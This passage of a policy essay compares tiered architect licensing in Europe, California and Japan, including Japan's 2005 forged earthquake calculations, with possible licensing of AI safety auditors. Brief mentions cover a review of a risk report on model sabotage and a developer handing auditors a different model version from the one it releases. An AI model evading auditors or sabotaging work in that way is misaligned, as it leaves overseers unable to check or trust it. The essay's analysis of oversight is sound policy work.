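# Architects' tiered licensing as a model for licensing AI safety auditors

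## What a license can restrict, and who would hold one in AI

An occupational license is official permission to do a kind of work that the law otherwise forbids. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 21.8% of employed people in the United States held one in 2018. Physicians need a license to treat patients. In many places architects need one to design buildings, but often only larger ones, so anyone may design a small house.

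AI auditing is a much newer occupation than architecture. An AI auditor is a person or organization that assesses an AI system, a model or its developer on behalf of someone else. Lawmakers have only recently started to decide who may do this work. California, for example, passed a law in 2026 providing for a registry of AI auditors. One possible design, based on architects' licensing, would reserve the most consequential audits for licensed people and leave the rest unrestricted. The analogy may not hold, and the nearest proposals in the AI literature are based on medicine and financial auditing, not building law.

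### Title, practice and exemption

Professional law mainly uses protected titles, reserved practices and exemptions. A protected title is a name that only people on an official register may use. In the Netherlands, according to the European Commission's *Mutual evaluation of regulated professions* (2015), the law protects the title "architect" but reserves no work for the people who hold it. A reserved practice is work that only licensed people may do, whatever they call themselves. In Belgium, for example, only a registered and insured architect may draw up plans for a project that needs a permit. An exemption lets unlicensed people do some work that would otherwise be reserved, such as designing small wood-frame houses in California.

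Countries combine these restrictions in different ways. The European Commission counted 25 European countries that regulated architects in some way and four that did not: Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Estonia. Ten reported both a protected title and reserved work. Germany is listed both among the countries that reserve work and among those that protect only the title, so the categories are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest.

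Countries also vary widely in what they reserve for license holders. Spain sorts buildings by purpose. Only architects may design homes, hospitals, schools and churches, but other professions may also design factories and transport buildings. Romania lets architectural technologists design buildings of "lower importance", though the Commission noted that nobody had explained how Romania draws that line. Technologists are a regulated profession there, so this is a lower tier of license more than an exemption. Ireland, the most suggestive case for AI, reserves the signing of compliance documents. Anyone may manage a construction project there, but an architect or engineer has to sign these documents at the design stage and again at completion.

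### From certification to license

These levers give a rough ranking of credentials, which the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) sets out for US states. Certification, the mildest, means that a public or private body confirms that someone meets a standard. People without it may not call themselves certified, but they can still do the same work. Registration, in the association's sense, means giving the state a name, an address and a description of services before starting work. It requires no proof of training, but nobody may work until they are registered. A license restricts both the title and the work to people who hold one.

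| Credential | Can an outsider use the title? | Can an outsider do the work? | Must a holder prove competence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registration | Yes | Not before joining the list | No |
| License | No | No | Yes |

Registration restricts work more than certification does, but it gives a client less information about skill. The terms are also used inconsistently. The United Kingdom's register of architects is open only to people with about seven years of education and practice, so "registered" there implies a good deal of proof. The National Governors Association gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who cannot lawfully provide certain services in a nursing facility without the certificate and so effectively holds a license. For any AI scheme, then, what happens to a person who lacks the credential is more informative than the credential's name.

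The association quotes four conditions from Nebraska's rules that must be met to justify the top rung. The work must be potentially harmful enough to justify keeping people out. Practitioners must work independently, where nobody can supervise them closely. The law must be able to define the work clearly enough to distinguish it from that of other regulated professions. And the work must not consist mostly of things the general public does anyway.

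AI auditing probably meets three of these conditions but has trouble with the definition. A bad audit of a dangerous model could do great harm, few people can check the work of an auditor who reads confidential records, and members of the public do not audit AI developers.

### What AI auditors do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, evaluation and auditing of the most capable, or "frontier", systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation measures or analyzes the properties of a system or of the organization that runs it. In an audit, which can combine the two, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to assure others that claims are accurate or that the developer meets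 a standard. The paper adds that an audit of frontier AI must rest on deep access to non-public information.

The label "AI safety auditor" covers several different jobs. One is checking whether a developer complies with a law or with its own safety framework, a written policy for keeping catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a framework review could work. The reviewer might break the framework into a list of controls and confirm each one, or into a set of processes and score how mature each is. The evidence could range from organization charts and internal reports to staff interviews and code.

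Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep the risk down if the company followed it perfectly. The distinction matters for licensing because a developer with a weak framework can still pass a compliance review. They also reserve the word "review" for assessments against standards that a company imposes on itself. To them, "audit" suggests legal duties, a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

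Another job is testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found in these tests. As of December 2025, other outside testers typically had much less access, the same as an ordinary user's.

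Auditors also review risk reports, in which a developer argues that its model is safe enough. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed one by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might carry out sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, where the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

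All this work was voluntary at the end of 2025, and only a few developers took part. Companies and evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and the results described systems at one point in time, though the systems kept changing.

There is also no settled definition of who counts as an auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of documents on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than half of them do not explicitly specify an auditor role. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete a set course in quality management. About two thirds of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so the finding reflects a young literature more than the practice of working auditors. Still, a legislator looking for a definition of the job in that literature would often not find one.

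The candidates for AI safety auditing have different skills. Homewood and colleagues consider the Big Four accounting firms, evaluation firms such as METR, specialist AI audit firms, security testers, consultants and law firms. Their most modest option uses a Big Four firm alone, and a more ambitious one pairs it with an evaluation firm. An accountant who can trace whether a company followed its procedures may not be able to tell whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the reverse may be true of a biosecurity tester. A single license for "AI auditors" would have to cover both kinds of expertise or leave one out.

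### Designers and checkers

The comparison with architects has a more basic problem. An architect designs a building. An AI auditor checks something that other people have designed. The architect's direct counterpart is the AI engineer, and the auditor's is the building inspector, or the building official who checks plans and issues permits. (Inspectors can need credentials of their own, as they do in England.)

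Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has proposed licensing AI engineers, first in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and then at length in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Anyone building commercial AI products would need a license, preferably from a federal body. Applicants would complete standardized training and show competence. A board of practitioners and members of the public would define "AI engineering", oversee technical and ethical standards, and punish violations with anything from a fine to loss of the license. Injured people could sue individual engineers for malpractice, and courts would judge an engineer's conduct against the profession's own standards. Sharma hopes licensing would also protect engineers, since someone whose license is at stake has a strong reason to refuse an employer's demand for a rushed release.

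The standard objection is that AI has no settled body of good practice to enforce. Sharma attributes a version of it to the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who doubts that a professional standard of care suits such a new field. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is the reason to professionalize, because the institutions would force it to mature. That seems a better answer for training and discipline than for malpractice, because a board can begin with crude minimum rules and improve them, while a court needs some accepted practice to compare the engineer's conduct with. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, reacting to the proposal in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), saw the appeal but doubted that it was feasible, and noted that people have argued for decades about licensing software engineers the way states license lawyers and architects.

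Sharma's plan exempts academic research and open-source work from licensing, on the ground that researchers are not building systems for the public. Whether work needs a license therefore depends on its commercial purpose rather than its danger. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Brundage and colleagues that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

Sharma also leaves open whether "AI engineering" includes testing models. If the board decided it does, some of the people who now test models for dangerous capabilities might need an engineer's license, and the distinction between designers and checkers would become less clear.

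The line between design and checking blurs in construction as well. The European Commission found that Germany had in recent years given architects much of the inspection work that authorities used to do, and that Italian architects drew up certificates and carried out technical inspections. The Commission could not tell whether one person in Italy may do both on the same project. An architect's license can therefore cover checking as well as design, which gives the analogy some support.

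The case for outside AI auditors rests largely on distrust of companies that check their own work. An architect can openly serve a client and still be a good architect, but people may not believe even a competent auditor who depends on the developer for income or access. A license that tested only skill would leave out the independence that people also want from an audit.

The closest thing to a tiered license for auditors is an accreditation program that Brundage and colleagues recommend. A foundation tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialty endorsements would cover fields such as biosecurity or information security. Organizations could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and their quality controls, and people without accreditation could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis.

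By the definitions above this is certification, because uncertified people could still lawfully perform audits. It would be closer to a license if governments required audits by accredited auditors before buying AI services, as the same paper suggests. Its tiers also depend on the auditor's skills, whereas the architects' exemptions depend on the building. The program has no equivalent of the small house that anyone may design.

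Parts of such a system already exist. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, specifies who may audit and certify a company's management system for AI. It covers the auditor's impartiality, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover the evidence the auditor has to see. The UK government has also published a roadmap for making third-party AI assurance a profession.

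Whether a license goes to the engineer or to the auditor, the people drafting it have to decide how to define the limit of unlicensed work. Building laws can use a number that anyone can check, such as the number of stories. AI laws have used training compute, the developer's revenue and how the system is used, but none of these measures capability directly.

Whoever sets the tiers must also decide what keeps the unlicensed work safe. A small house designed by an amateur may still need a permit and an inspection, and the Commission observed that such checks can serve the same purpose as restricting who may design. Denmark, which does not regulate architects, reported an insurance requirement as a safeguard. It is much less clear who would do the building official's job for an AI system that falls below the licensing threshold.

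## California: small wood-frame houses are open to unlicensed designers

California reserves the title "architect" and most building design for licensed people, but it lets anyone design a short list of small, simple projects. The exemption depends as much on the type of structural framing and the local building official's judgment as on size, though people usually summarize it as two stories and four homes.

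### The title, the offense and the license

Under *Business and Professions Code section 5536* (Public.Law), an unlicensed person commits a misdemeanor by using the title "architect" or any "confusingly similar" term, using an architect's stamp, or advertising as an "architectural designer". The penalty is a fine of $100 to $5,000, up to a year in county jail, or both.

The California Architects Board, the state agency that licenses architects, applies the rule strictly. Its *Enforcement Actions* page records a $1,000 fine for an unlicensed Oakland drafter whose website offered "architectural" drafting services. People may call themselves "building designers" if they do not suggest that the state has registered or licensed them, according to the board's *Building Official Information Guide* (2021).

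A separate provision, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 5536.1*, makes it a misdemeanor with the same penalties for an unlicensed person to prepare plans or specifications for a non-exempt building. *Any Other Name*, an article in the magazine Comstock's, describes a designer in Manteca who never claimed to be an architect but whom the Board fined $500 in 2006 for merely proposing to draw plans for a 12-unit townhouse.

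Architects share this reserved work with engineers. The California Architects Board's *Design Limitations for Professionals* shows that structural engineers may design any building, civil engineers may design any building except hospitals and public schools, and architects may design everything except the structural portion of a hospital. So among buildings that require a licensed designer, California sets a second limit based on what the building is for.

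An unlicensed drafter may also prepare plans for a large building under an architect's "responsible control", as long as the architect signs and stamps them. The California Architects Board describes stamping plans that the architect neither prepared nor controlled as aiding and abetting unlicensed practice. The license therefore restricts who may take responsibility for the plans. A license for AI auditors could work the same way, with unlicensed analysts running the tests and a licensed auditor taking responsibility for the result.

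Getting an architect's license in California takes eight years of education and training. According to the California Architects Board's *Becoming a Licensed Architect*, candidates can count five years of architectural education or its equivalent toward the total, or complete all eight years through work alone. They must also complete a structured experience program and pass every division of the national Architect Registration Examination. Since October 2025, the Board has let candidates take the exams before they document their experience, but they still need all eight years to get the license.

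The last requirement is a multiple-choice state exam. The California Architects Board's *California Supplemental Examination (CSE)* describes it as a test of entry-level competence in conditions particular to California.

### What anyone may design

*Business and Professions Code section 5537* exempts four kinds of building from the architect licensing requirement, and *Business and Professions Code section 5538* also exempts small alterations (both on Public.Law).

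| Exempt work | Limits in the statute |
|---|---|
| Single-family houses | Wood frame; no more than two stories and a basement |
| Multiple dwellings | Wood frame; no more than two stories and a basement; no more than four units, including when several buildings form a complex on one lot |
| Garages and other structures that belong to these homes | Wood frame; no more than two stories and a basement |
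| Agricultural and ranch buildings | Wood frame; not exempt if the building official finds an undue risk to public health, safety or welfare |
| Storefronts, interior alterations or additions, fixtures, cabinetwork, furniture, appliances and equipment | Nonstructural or nonseismic; related changes to the building must not affect its structural system or safety |

The engineers' licensing law contains the same four building exemptions, in Business and Professions Code section 6737.1. Without that second list, a person designing a house could comply with the architects' law and still break the engineers' law.

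The exemption depends on the building material, even for trivial buildings. The California Architects Board advises that a metal-framed greenhouse for the owner's personal use is not exempt, because section 5537 covers only wood frames. Under *Health and Safety Code section 18944.32*, the state's rules on straw-bale houses do not remove the need for a licensed professional when the structure departs from conventional wood framing.

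The exemption for alterations, by contrast, has no size limit in state law. An unlicensed person who may not design a three-story house may still plan interior work in any type of building, if the work does not affect the building's structure or safety and the building official approves. Even a small job may still require a licensed professional. Under the Board's guide, earthquake bracing for a raised computer floor is work for an architect or engineer, and the local official decides whether replacing a fire-rated door is too.

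### Three projects under the statute

Under section 5537, someone with no training can design a two-story wood-frame house for a neighbor without a license if the design follows the building code's standard framing throughout. The designer must sign the plans, because section 5536.1 requires a signature from everyone who prepares plans for others. Owners who draw their own exempt houses don't have to sign, although a building official may ask them to.

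The California Architects Board notes that grading and drainage plans require a license even when the house is exempt. Adding a third story would remove the exemption for the whole house. Comstock's reports that in 2006 the Board fined a man $1,000 on two counts after he agreed to prepare "architectural drawings" for a three-story house in El Dorado Hills.

Suppose the neighbor wants the same two-story house, but with an open living room so wide that the beam over it must span farther than the standard framing rules allow. The house is the same size, but under section 5537, if any portion of an exempt building "deviates from substantial compliance" with conventional framing requirements, the building official must require plans for that portion from an architect or engineer. The professional stamps and signs only the documents for that portion, and the original designer can still design the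 rest.

This reserves scarce expertise for the difficult part of the house and leaves the routine work open, but someone has to decide where the difficult part ends. A long beam puts more load on the posts and footings under it, so the "portion" may be larger than the living room ceiling. A similar AI rule would require a licensed auditor only for the unfamiliar features of a small system. That might suit a new tool or safeguard that developers add to a model, but it would be harder to apply to the model itself, which nobody can divide into separate parts as they can a house.

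Suppose an unlicensed designer plans three two-story fourplexes on one lot, all with standard framing. Each building would be exempt by itself, but together they contain 12 homes. Section 5537 bars an unlicensed person from designing clusters of buildings that form an apartment or condominium complex of more than four units on a "lawfully divided lot". The designer therefore needs a license, or a licensed person in control of the work.

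The California Architects Board also counts existing homes toward the limit, so if a lot already has a house, an unlicensed person may design at most three more units there. But the count is per lot, so three fourplexes on three lawfully separate lots would seem to stay within the exemption. The statute therefore closes the easiest way around the limit, which is to add more buildings to the same lot, but it relies on land law to restrict dividing the lot itself. A law with a training-compute threshold for AI would need a similar rule for adding up related work, and it would have no ready-made unit like the lot.

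### Local officials can narrow the exemption

As written, section 5537 lets a building official override the exemption because of undue risk only for farm buildings. But the California Architects Board says in its guide that an official may require an architect or engineer for part or all of any exempt structure that poses an undue risk, because the licensing law does not take away the official's authority to protect the public. The City of San José also tells applicants that its building official may require a professional for all or part of any project.

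Some cities have gone beyond case-by-case decisions and tightened the general rule. The City of Mountain View's *Professional Design Limitations* allows unlicensed designers two homes per lot, half the state limit. The City of Torrance's *California Residential Code*, which the city revised in 2026, effectively ends the exemption for houses in areas of high earthquake risk (Seismic Design Categories D0, D1 and D2) by requiring an architect's or engineer's stamp for every wood-frame dwelling there.

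Cities also use measures that do not appear in section 5537, such as floor area. Mountain View requires a professional for interior work in shops, offices and some other buildings if tall partitions or ceiling work cover more than 3,000 square feet, and San José has a similar rule. Both cities also require professionals for schools, assembly halls and buildings with hazardous contents. San José requires them for storage racks over eight feet high and for cripple walls (the short walls between a foundation and the first floor) over four feet.

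Not every city describes the state limit accurately. The City of Elk Grove's *Buildings Exempt from Licensed Architect or Registered Engineer Requirements* repeats the state list almost word for word, but the City of Garden Grove's *When Registered Design Professional Is Required* puts the limit for houses at three stories. A city bulletin presumably cannot override state law, so an unlicensed designer who relied on Garden Grove's to draw a three-story house could be committing a crime.

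All this makes the exemption's limit harder to predict than "two stories and four units" suggests. A designer has to read the statute and the city's rules, and may still need to ask the building official. That is tolerable for a house, because the official is local and the designer can ask before drawing much. Leaving some cases to the official also means that the legislature did not have to foresee every dangerous small building.

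### Why the exemption can work

As the framing condition suggests, an amateur can design a safe house mainly because California's building code contains prescriptive rules, which specify the parts and how to join them. The designer does not have to calculate whether the structure will stand. According to Mountain View, the conventional framing rules are in chapter 23 of the California Building Code and chapters 5, 6 and 8 of the California Residential Code.

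These rules are detailed. In Torrance's version, a builder may fasten a one-by-six-inch sheathing board at each support with three box nails, each 2½ inches long and 0.113 inches thick, or two slightly thicker common nails, among other options. Another table sets bracing requirements by earthquake category. In its high-risk categories, the city also bans staples in roofs, floors and wall bracing.

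Someone with engineering knowledge worked out the numbers in the standard tables, so the person drawing the house only has to look them up. The exemption therefore applies where existing engineering covers the design. If the design falls outside the tables, the statute requires a professional to do the calculations. The story limit and the framing condition work together, since standard tables are practical for low wood-frame houses.

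AI developers do not yet have tables like these, where they could look up a combination of model size, training data and safeguards and find that the result is safe. A law that exempted AI systems below a compute threshold would copy California's story limit without the engineering that makes small houses predictable. This seems a more serious weakness in the analogy than the choice of threshold. It would matter less if small AI systems could do little harm however badly they were designed, but California's exemption does not rest on that assumption about houses, since a badly framed two-story house can kill the people in it.

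The second safeguard is the official who checks the plans. According to the California Architects Board, officials rely on the licensing boards to ensure that professionals are competent, and the boards rely on officials to ensure that only licensed people submit plans for non-exempt buildings. Officials should check the license when they first receive the plans. In Elk Grove, staff do not accept non-exempt plans for review if the person in charge lacks the required registration.

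The designer of an exempt house usually has no license to check, so the local official has to judge the plans alone. Comstock's observes that no local official will issue a permit for an unsound design, and that many unlicensed builders and designers are qualified for this work. Doug McCauley, then the Board's executive officer, told the magazine that contractors, engineers and local inspectors provide several more chances to catch a mistake.

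These are reasons to expect exempt houses to be safe, but neither the magazine nor McCauley gave a failure rate for them. The Board's enforcement figures don't provide one either. In fiscal year 2009 it investigated 282 complaints and resolved more than 200 with citations or cease-and-desist orders, but about two thirds of its citations concerned people who directly or indirectly called themselves architects. The California Architects Board's *Most Common Violations of the Architects Practice Act*, from June 2025, puts the caseload at up to 500 complaints a year and also lists misuse of the title and unlicensed practice among the most common violations. These figures track violations of the law and don't show whether exempt or non-exempt buildings are sound. New Zealand's experience, where thousands of small houses leaked, is a reason not to assume that they are.

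Torrance requires a professional's stamp on every wood-frame house where the earthquake risk is high, even though the city has the prescriptive tables and a building official. Its officials apparently don't think that tables and plan checks are enough there.

### A middle grade that California closed

California's first architects' law, in 1901, let unlicensed people design buildings if they told the client in writing that they were not architects. The California Architects Board's *Sunset Review Report 2023* (2023) calls this a "quasi-title act" because its main effect was to protect the title "architect". In 1963 the state made unlicensed practice a misdemeanor, and the law became a restriction on who could do the work.

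A year later, the Board began to register "building designers", a recognized occupation below architects. It accepted new registrations until 1968 and continued to regulate existing registrants through 1985. About 700 were active at the end, and about 300 of them applied for and received architects' licenses. From January 1986 it was a misdemeanor to call oneself a "registered building designer".

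The Board's history gives these dates but doesn't explain why the state created the grade or closed it. The timing suggests that the grade was a transitional measure for people who had lawfully designed buildings without a license before 1963 and now needed one. A register that opened in 1964 and stopped taking names four years later would have let them keep working. If so, the grade differed from Japan's licenses graded by building size, which are a lasting system. A new license for AI auditors would face the same problem, because some people already do the work. California had used a simpler solution in 1901, when it gave more than 250 practicing architects licenses without an exam.

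Every US state and territory now licenses architects, and none has ever repealed the requirement, but California came close in the late 1970s, as Archinect's *When California Tried to Abolish Architectural Licensure* recounts. In 1978 a task force under Leo McCarthy, the speaker of the State Assembly, concluded that the architects' board provided "virtually no public protection" and mainly served the profession by guarding its title and limiting entry. The next year Governor Jerry Brown proposed to abolish or phase out 15 licensing boards, including the one for architects but not the one for engineers.

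The architects replied that their license protected health and safety just as the engineers' license did. Their board also proposed a state exam on local matters such as earthquakes and energy use. It introduced the exam in 1987, and that exam later became today's supplemental exam. Brown's proposal passed the Assembly but failed in the Senate. McCarthy blamed the boards and professions, which had hired lobbyists to win over individual senators. The license survived a political fight in which its holders had much more at stake than anyone else, so its survival is weak evidence that it made buildings safer.

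## Japan: three grades of architect and the forged calculations of 2005

Japan has licensed architects in grades since 1950, while California closed its middle grade in 1985. Each Japanese grade has its own limits on the size and material of the buildings its holders may design, so Japan's system is a closer model than California's for licensing AI auditors in tiers. It also failed badly, because an architect with the top grade forged earthquake calculations for years and both public and private checkers passed them. The forgeries became public in 2005.

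### Limits by material, height and floor area

The Japanese license covers structural engineering as well as architecture. According to GFDRR, a World Bank program on disaster risk, the 1950 law created several grades so there would be enough licensed people to design houses during the postwar shortage. The land ministry licenses first-class architects, and prefectural governors license second-class and wooden-building architects. A chart from Fukushima City lists the national limits in force since 2025.

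| Who may design the building | Wood | Steel, concrete and other materials |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Up to two stories and 100 m² | Up to two stories and 30 m² |
| Wooden-building architect | Up to two stories and 300 m² | Same as anyone |
| Second-class architect | Up to three stories and 16 m high; at most 1,000 m² if it has more than one story | Up to three stories, 16 m high and 300 m² |
| First-class architect | No limit | No limit |

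Schools, hospitals, theaters, department stores and some other public buildings also need a first-class architect once they exceed 500 square meters. An unlicensed person can design a two-story wooden house of 100 square meters (about 1,080 square feet), but can design a concrete building only if it is less than a third of that size.

Unlike California's exemption, these limits do not depend on whether the framing is conventional, so a designer can usually tell from the drawings alone which license a building needs. However, this also means that people without a license may design a small wooden house with an unusual structure. Prefectures can set stricter limits. Osaka Prefecture's *建築士でなければできない設計又は工事監理*, a guide to work that only architects may do, gives 50 square meters as the limit for unlicensed design of mainly residential buildings in its city planning areas.

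Many of the size limits are old. The 1951 *Law for Partial Amendments to the Architects Law* already reserved buildings of more than 1,000 square meters and two or more stories for first-class architects. Under the same law, only the new part of an extended building counts toward the limits. Unlicensed designers could therefore apparently design a series of small additions, whereas California counts the homes already on the lot.

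For many small buildings, Japan also let an architect's license replace part of the official review. In city planning areas, officials skipped the structural part of the plan review for a typical two-story wooden house if an architect had designed it and supervised the construction. According to Fukui Prefecture's leaflet on the April 2025 reform, *建築基準法・建築物省エネ法 令和７年４月改正予定について*, only single-story buildings of up to 200 square meters now qualify for the shorter review. As a result, officials now also review the structural plans of most architect-designed houses.

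Candidates for every grade take an academic test and a drafting and design test. First-class candidates have to know about planning, building services, law and construction. GFDRR reports that in 2015, 12.4% of candidates passed for the first class, 21.5% for the second class and 27.3% for the wooden-building license. These rates don't show exactly how much harder the first-class exam is, because different people take each exam.

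Japan is now making the license easier to get because its architects are aging. MLIT's *「建築士法の一部を改正する法律」の概要* (2026), the land ministry's outline of a new amendment, explains that students will be able to take the exams before they graduate. People without an architecture degree have needed seven years of experience for the two lower grades. They will be able to sit the exam after two years and get the license after four. A government short of AI auditors would probably face the same pressure to lower its entry requirements, because any scheme that reserves work for license holders needs enough of them.

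### How the forged calculations passed

Before construction starts, a checker must confirm that the plans meet the technical rules, and has almost no discretion to refuse plans that do. Until the late 1990s only local officials did this work, and each handled more than 600 confirmations a year. After the 1995 Kobe earthquake exposed defects that final inspections would have caught, Japan let private companies confirm plans and inspect buildings too. The owner chooses between a public office and a company.

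The change made inspections more common. MLIT reported in a white paper that the share of buildings inspected on completion rose from about 38% in fiscal year 1998 to about 73% in 2004. By then, private companies were checking about 420,000 designs a year and local governments about 330,000, according to The Japan Times.

Hidetsugu Aneha, a first-class architect with a small firm near Tokyo, did structural calculations for condominiums and hotels, often as a subcontractor to the lead design firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety* reports that he specified steel bars too thin and too few to withstand a major earthquake.

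A structural calculation first works out the forces that the building's weight and an earthquake would put on each beam and column, then tests whether each is strong enough to bear them. MLIT's *指定確認検査機関等への立入検査の結果について*, the ministry's report on its inspections of private checkers, describes forged calculations in which the strength test used smaller forces than the first step had produced, so weak beams appeared to pass.

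A checker could have caught this by comparing the two sets of numbers. But the calculations for a ten-story building could fill 200 to 300 pages, and an official at one certification agency told The Japan Times (*Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation*) that checking everything was impossible.

Around April 2004, someone raised doubts about structural calculations with Nihon ERI, a private checking company, which treated the problem as an error in one application and did not tell the authorities. On October 26, 2005, the president of another checking company, eHomes, emailed the land ministry (MLIT) about forged calculations. MLIT's *構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会 報告書* (2006), the report of the ministry's emergency committee on the scandal, criticizes officials for acting slowly on the email and for taking another week to inform the minister after they had confirmed the forgery. The ministry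 announced the first 21 cases on November 17, and Aneha lost his license in December.

Aneha had worked on 205 buildings. By the end of March 2006 investigators had found forged calculations for 98 of them, some dating from around 1998. They had also found three forgeries by a firm called Something, whose president was a first-class architect, and five by a second-class architect, which brought the total to 106. Four more buildings had apparent errors. Officials had checked the strength of 88 of these 110 buildings, and 75 fell below the legal minimum. That measure was disputed, because some buildings that failed under one method of calculation passed under another.

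The harm was severe even though no building collapsed. Officials judged that 11 condominium buildings might fall in an earthquake that properly built ones would survive, and ordered the residents out. The seller went bankrupt, leaving the owners with mortgages on worthless homes and most of the cost of replacing them.

### Why neither the license nor the checks stopped it

Aneha claimed that builders had pressed him to use less steel. According to Construction Briefing (2008), he told parliament that Kimura Construction had threatened to take its work elsewhere. The company admitted pressing him to cut costs, but said it had trusted him as an expert and did not think he was breaking the law. The MLIT committee concluded that he ignored the legal minimum because he could not meet both it and his clients' demands on cost. It also described a later case in which someone forged calculations without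 the client's involvement, so commercial pressure is only part of the explanation.

The exam had tested whether Aneha knew how to design a building, but it could not show whether he would do so honestly ten years later. The license also did little to expose him. At the time, the law required only one licensed architect's name on an application, even when several had worked on it. Aneha was the named designer for three of the first 21 buildings with forged calculations. The architects in charge of the others submitted his calculations without checking them, and the committee found that such architects often could not have spotted a defect. A licensed AI auditor who signs for a team of specialists could also be unable to spot defects in their work.

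The forgeries got past 29 public offices and six private companies, which were chosen and paid by their clients. Dana Buntrock, an architecture scholar quoted in Inman's *Earthquake code snafu raises disaster concerns worldwide* (2005), said the most popular companies were cheap and quick and had reviewed the vast majority of the substandard buildings known at the time. eHomes alone missed 37 of Aneha's forgeries, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *EHomes head admits faking papers*. The committee agreed that competition on price and speed had led some companies to check carelessly.

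But the public offices, which did not depend on winning customers, also missed forgeries. The committee attributed this to officials falling behind the people they regulated. In 1950 many officials had designed public buildings themselves and knew more than the applicants. Later, local governments contracted out that design work, the calculations became more complex, and officials came to rely on the output of ministry-approved software. In its white paper, the ministry blamed the checking system as a whole and defended the decision to let companies do the checks. Although the ministry was defending its own policy, the failures in 29 public offices support its argument.

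The ministry inspected 50 private checking bodies in December 2005. At 46 of them, no one reported having considered, before the scandal, that the calculations might have been tampered with. At 24, staff had failed at least once to check whether the forces in the two steps matched. The bodies had an average of 13.3 qualified checkers each, of whom only 1.4 worked mainly on structures.

Separate reviews could miss the same forgery. Bureau Veritas Japan had given a housing-quality rating to forged work, and the person who assessed it was not the one who had confirmed the plans. Both missed the forgery, and the rating staff had not compared the forces. Some condominium buyers had also hired their own first-class architect, who held the top license, to check the structure. That architect did not suspect forgery and did not find it. Since an independent and competent reviewer could still miss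 the forgery, a license for AI auditors would also need to specify which records they must compare and which claims they may not take on trust.

eHomes had a problem of its own. Its president pleaded guilty to overstating the company's capital in 2001 to win its government approval, claiming the required ¥50 million when it had ¥23 million. The ministry revoked the approval in May 2006 and the company closed. That seems justified, but other checkers could have concluded that reporting a fraud they had missed would be bad for business. The committee recorded one suggestion for this problem, which was to punish forgers less if they confessed before a deadline, as competition law does for members of cartels.

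### A second reader and a higher grade

Parliament amended the building and architects' laws in 2006 (Takami, *Outline of the Kenchiku-shi Law (Architect/Engineer Law) Amendment*, 2007). The most direct change was a second review of the structural calculations for larger buildings, by a separate body that the government designates. As of 2018, according to GFDRR, this review covered reinforced-concrete buildings at least 20 meters tall, steel buildings of four or more stories and some others. The first checker cannot confirm the plans until the second review is complete.

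Japan also added a qualification above the first class, the structural-design first-class architect, which requires a first-class architect to have at least five years of structural design experience and complete a training course. Tsuyama City's *建築士の設計範囲*, a guide to what each grade may design, notes that since May 2009 one of these specialists has had to design the structure of large buildings or check that it complies. This makes it more likely that the person in charge understands the calculations, but it would not necessarily have excluded Aneha, who had specialized in structures for years.

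When police arrested Aneha and seven others in April 2006, the government also promised early passage of a bill to raise the maximum penalty for putting up shoddy buildings, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Aneha and seven associates in building fraud arrested* (2006). A court later sentenced Aneha to five years in prison and a ¥1.8 million fine, and he appealed.

Japan kept its private checkers, who by 2018 handled about 80% of confirmations. They have to pass a ministry exam, and their public counterparts also need a first-class license. England now sorts its inspectors into classes too. Japanese architects of every grade have to attend training every three years. In 2006 they could practice for life without renewing their license.

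The reforms slowed construction. An engineer at the consulting firm Arup Japan told The Tokyo Reporter that the new rules were complicated and time-consuming and were delaying projects. Housing starts fell sharply in 2007, when the stricter checks began, probably in part because approvals took longer. The minister defended the reforms, saying the old process had not been detailed enough.

The safety Japan got in return is harder to measure. After the scandal, NILIM, a state research institute, helped recheck the calculations for 103 buildings that private companies had approved and 389 condominiums and other buildings from across the country. Only about 1% of the buildings were not earthquake-resistant, but about 24% of the first group and 13% of the second had errors in their calculations. Most of the errors came from assumptions that the rules had left to the designer's judgment.

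Those figures describe buildings from the old system, so they do not measure the effect of the reforms. They do suggest that honest mistakes were much more common than dangerous designs, and a second expert should be good at finding mistakes. Japan has continued to recalculate samples of approved designs. This may be the easiest of its reforms to copy for AI, since a regulator could rerun some of an auditor's tests without trusting the auditor or the developer.

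Fraud continued elsewhere in the industry. NILIM describes a manufacturer, exposed in 2007, that submitted specially made samples of fireproof material for testing and then sold a different product. In 2015 and 2018, investigators found that companies had falsified data on parts that protect buildings from earthquakes. An AI developer could similarly give auditors a different version of a model from the one it releases. Even an auditor with the highest grade of license would miss that unless the law also gave auditors a way to check which version was in use.

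## New Zealand: small houses that leaked by the thousand

New Zealand's experience is evidence against the assumption behind California's and Japan's size limits, that small buildings are low risk. From the 1990s, builders in New Zealand put up tens of thousands of houses and apartments that let in rain, and many of their timber frames rotted. An exemption for small buildings can't explain these failures, because the law protected the title "architect" but reserved no design work for architects.

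### How the water got in

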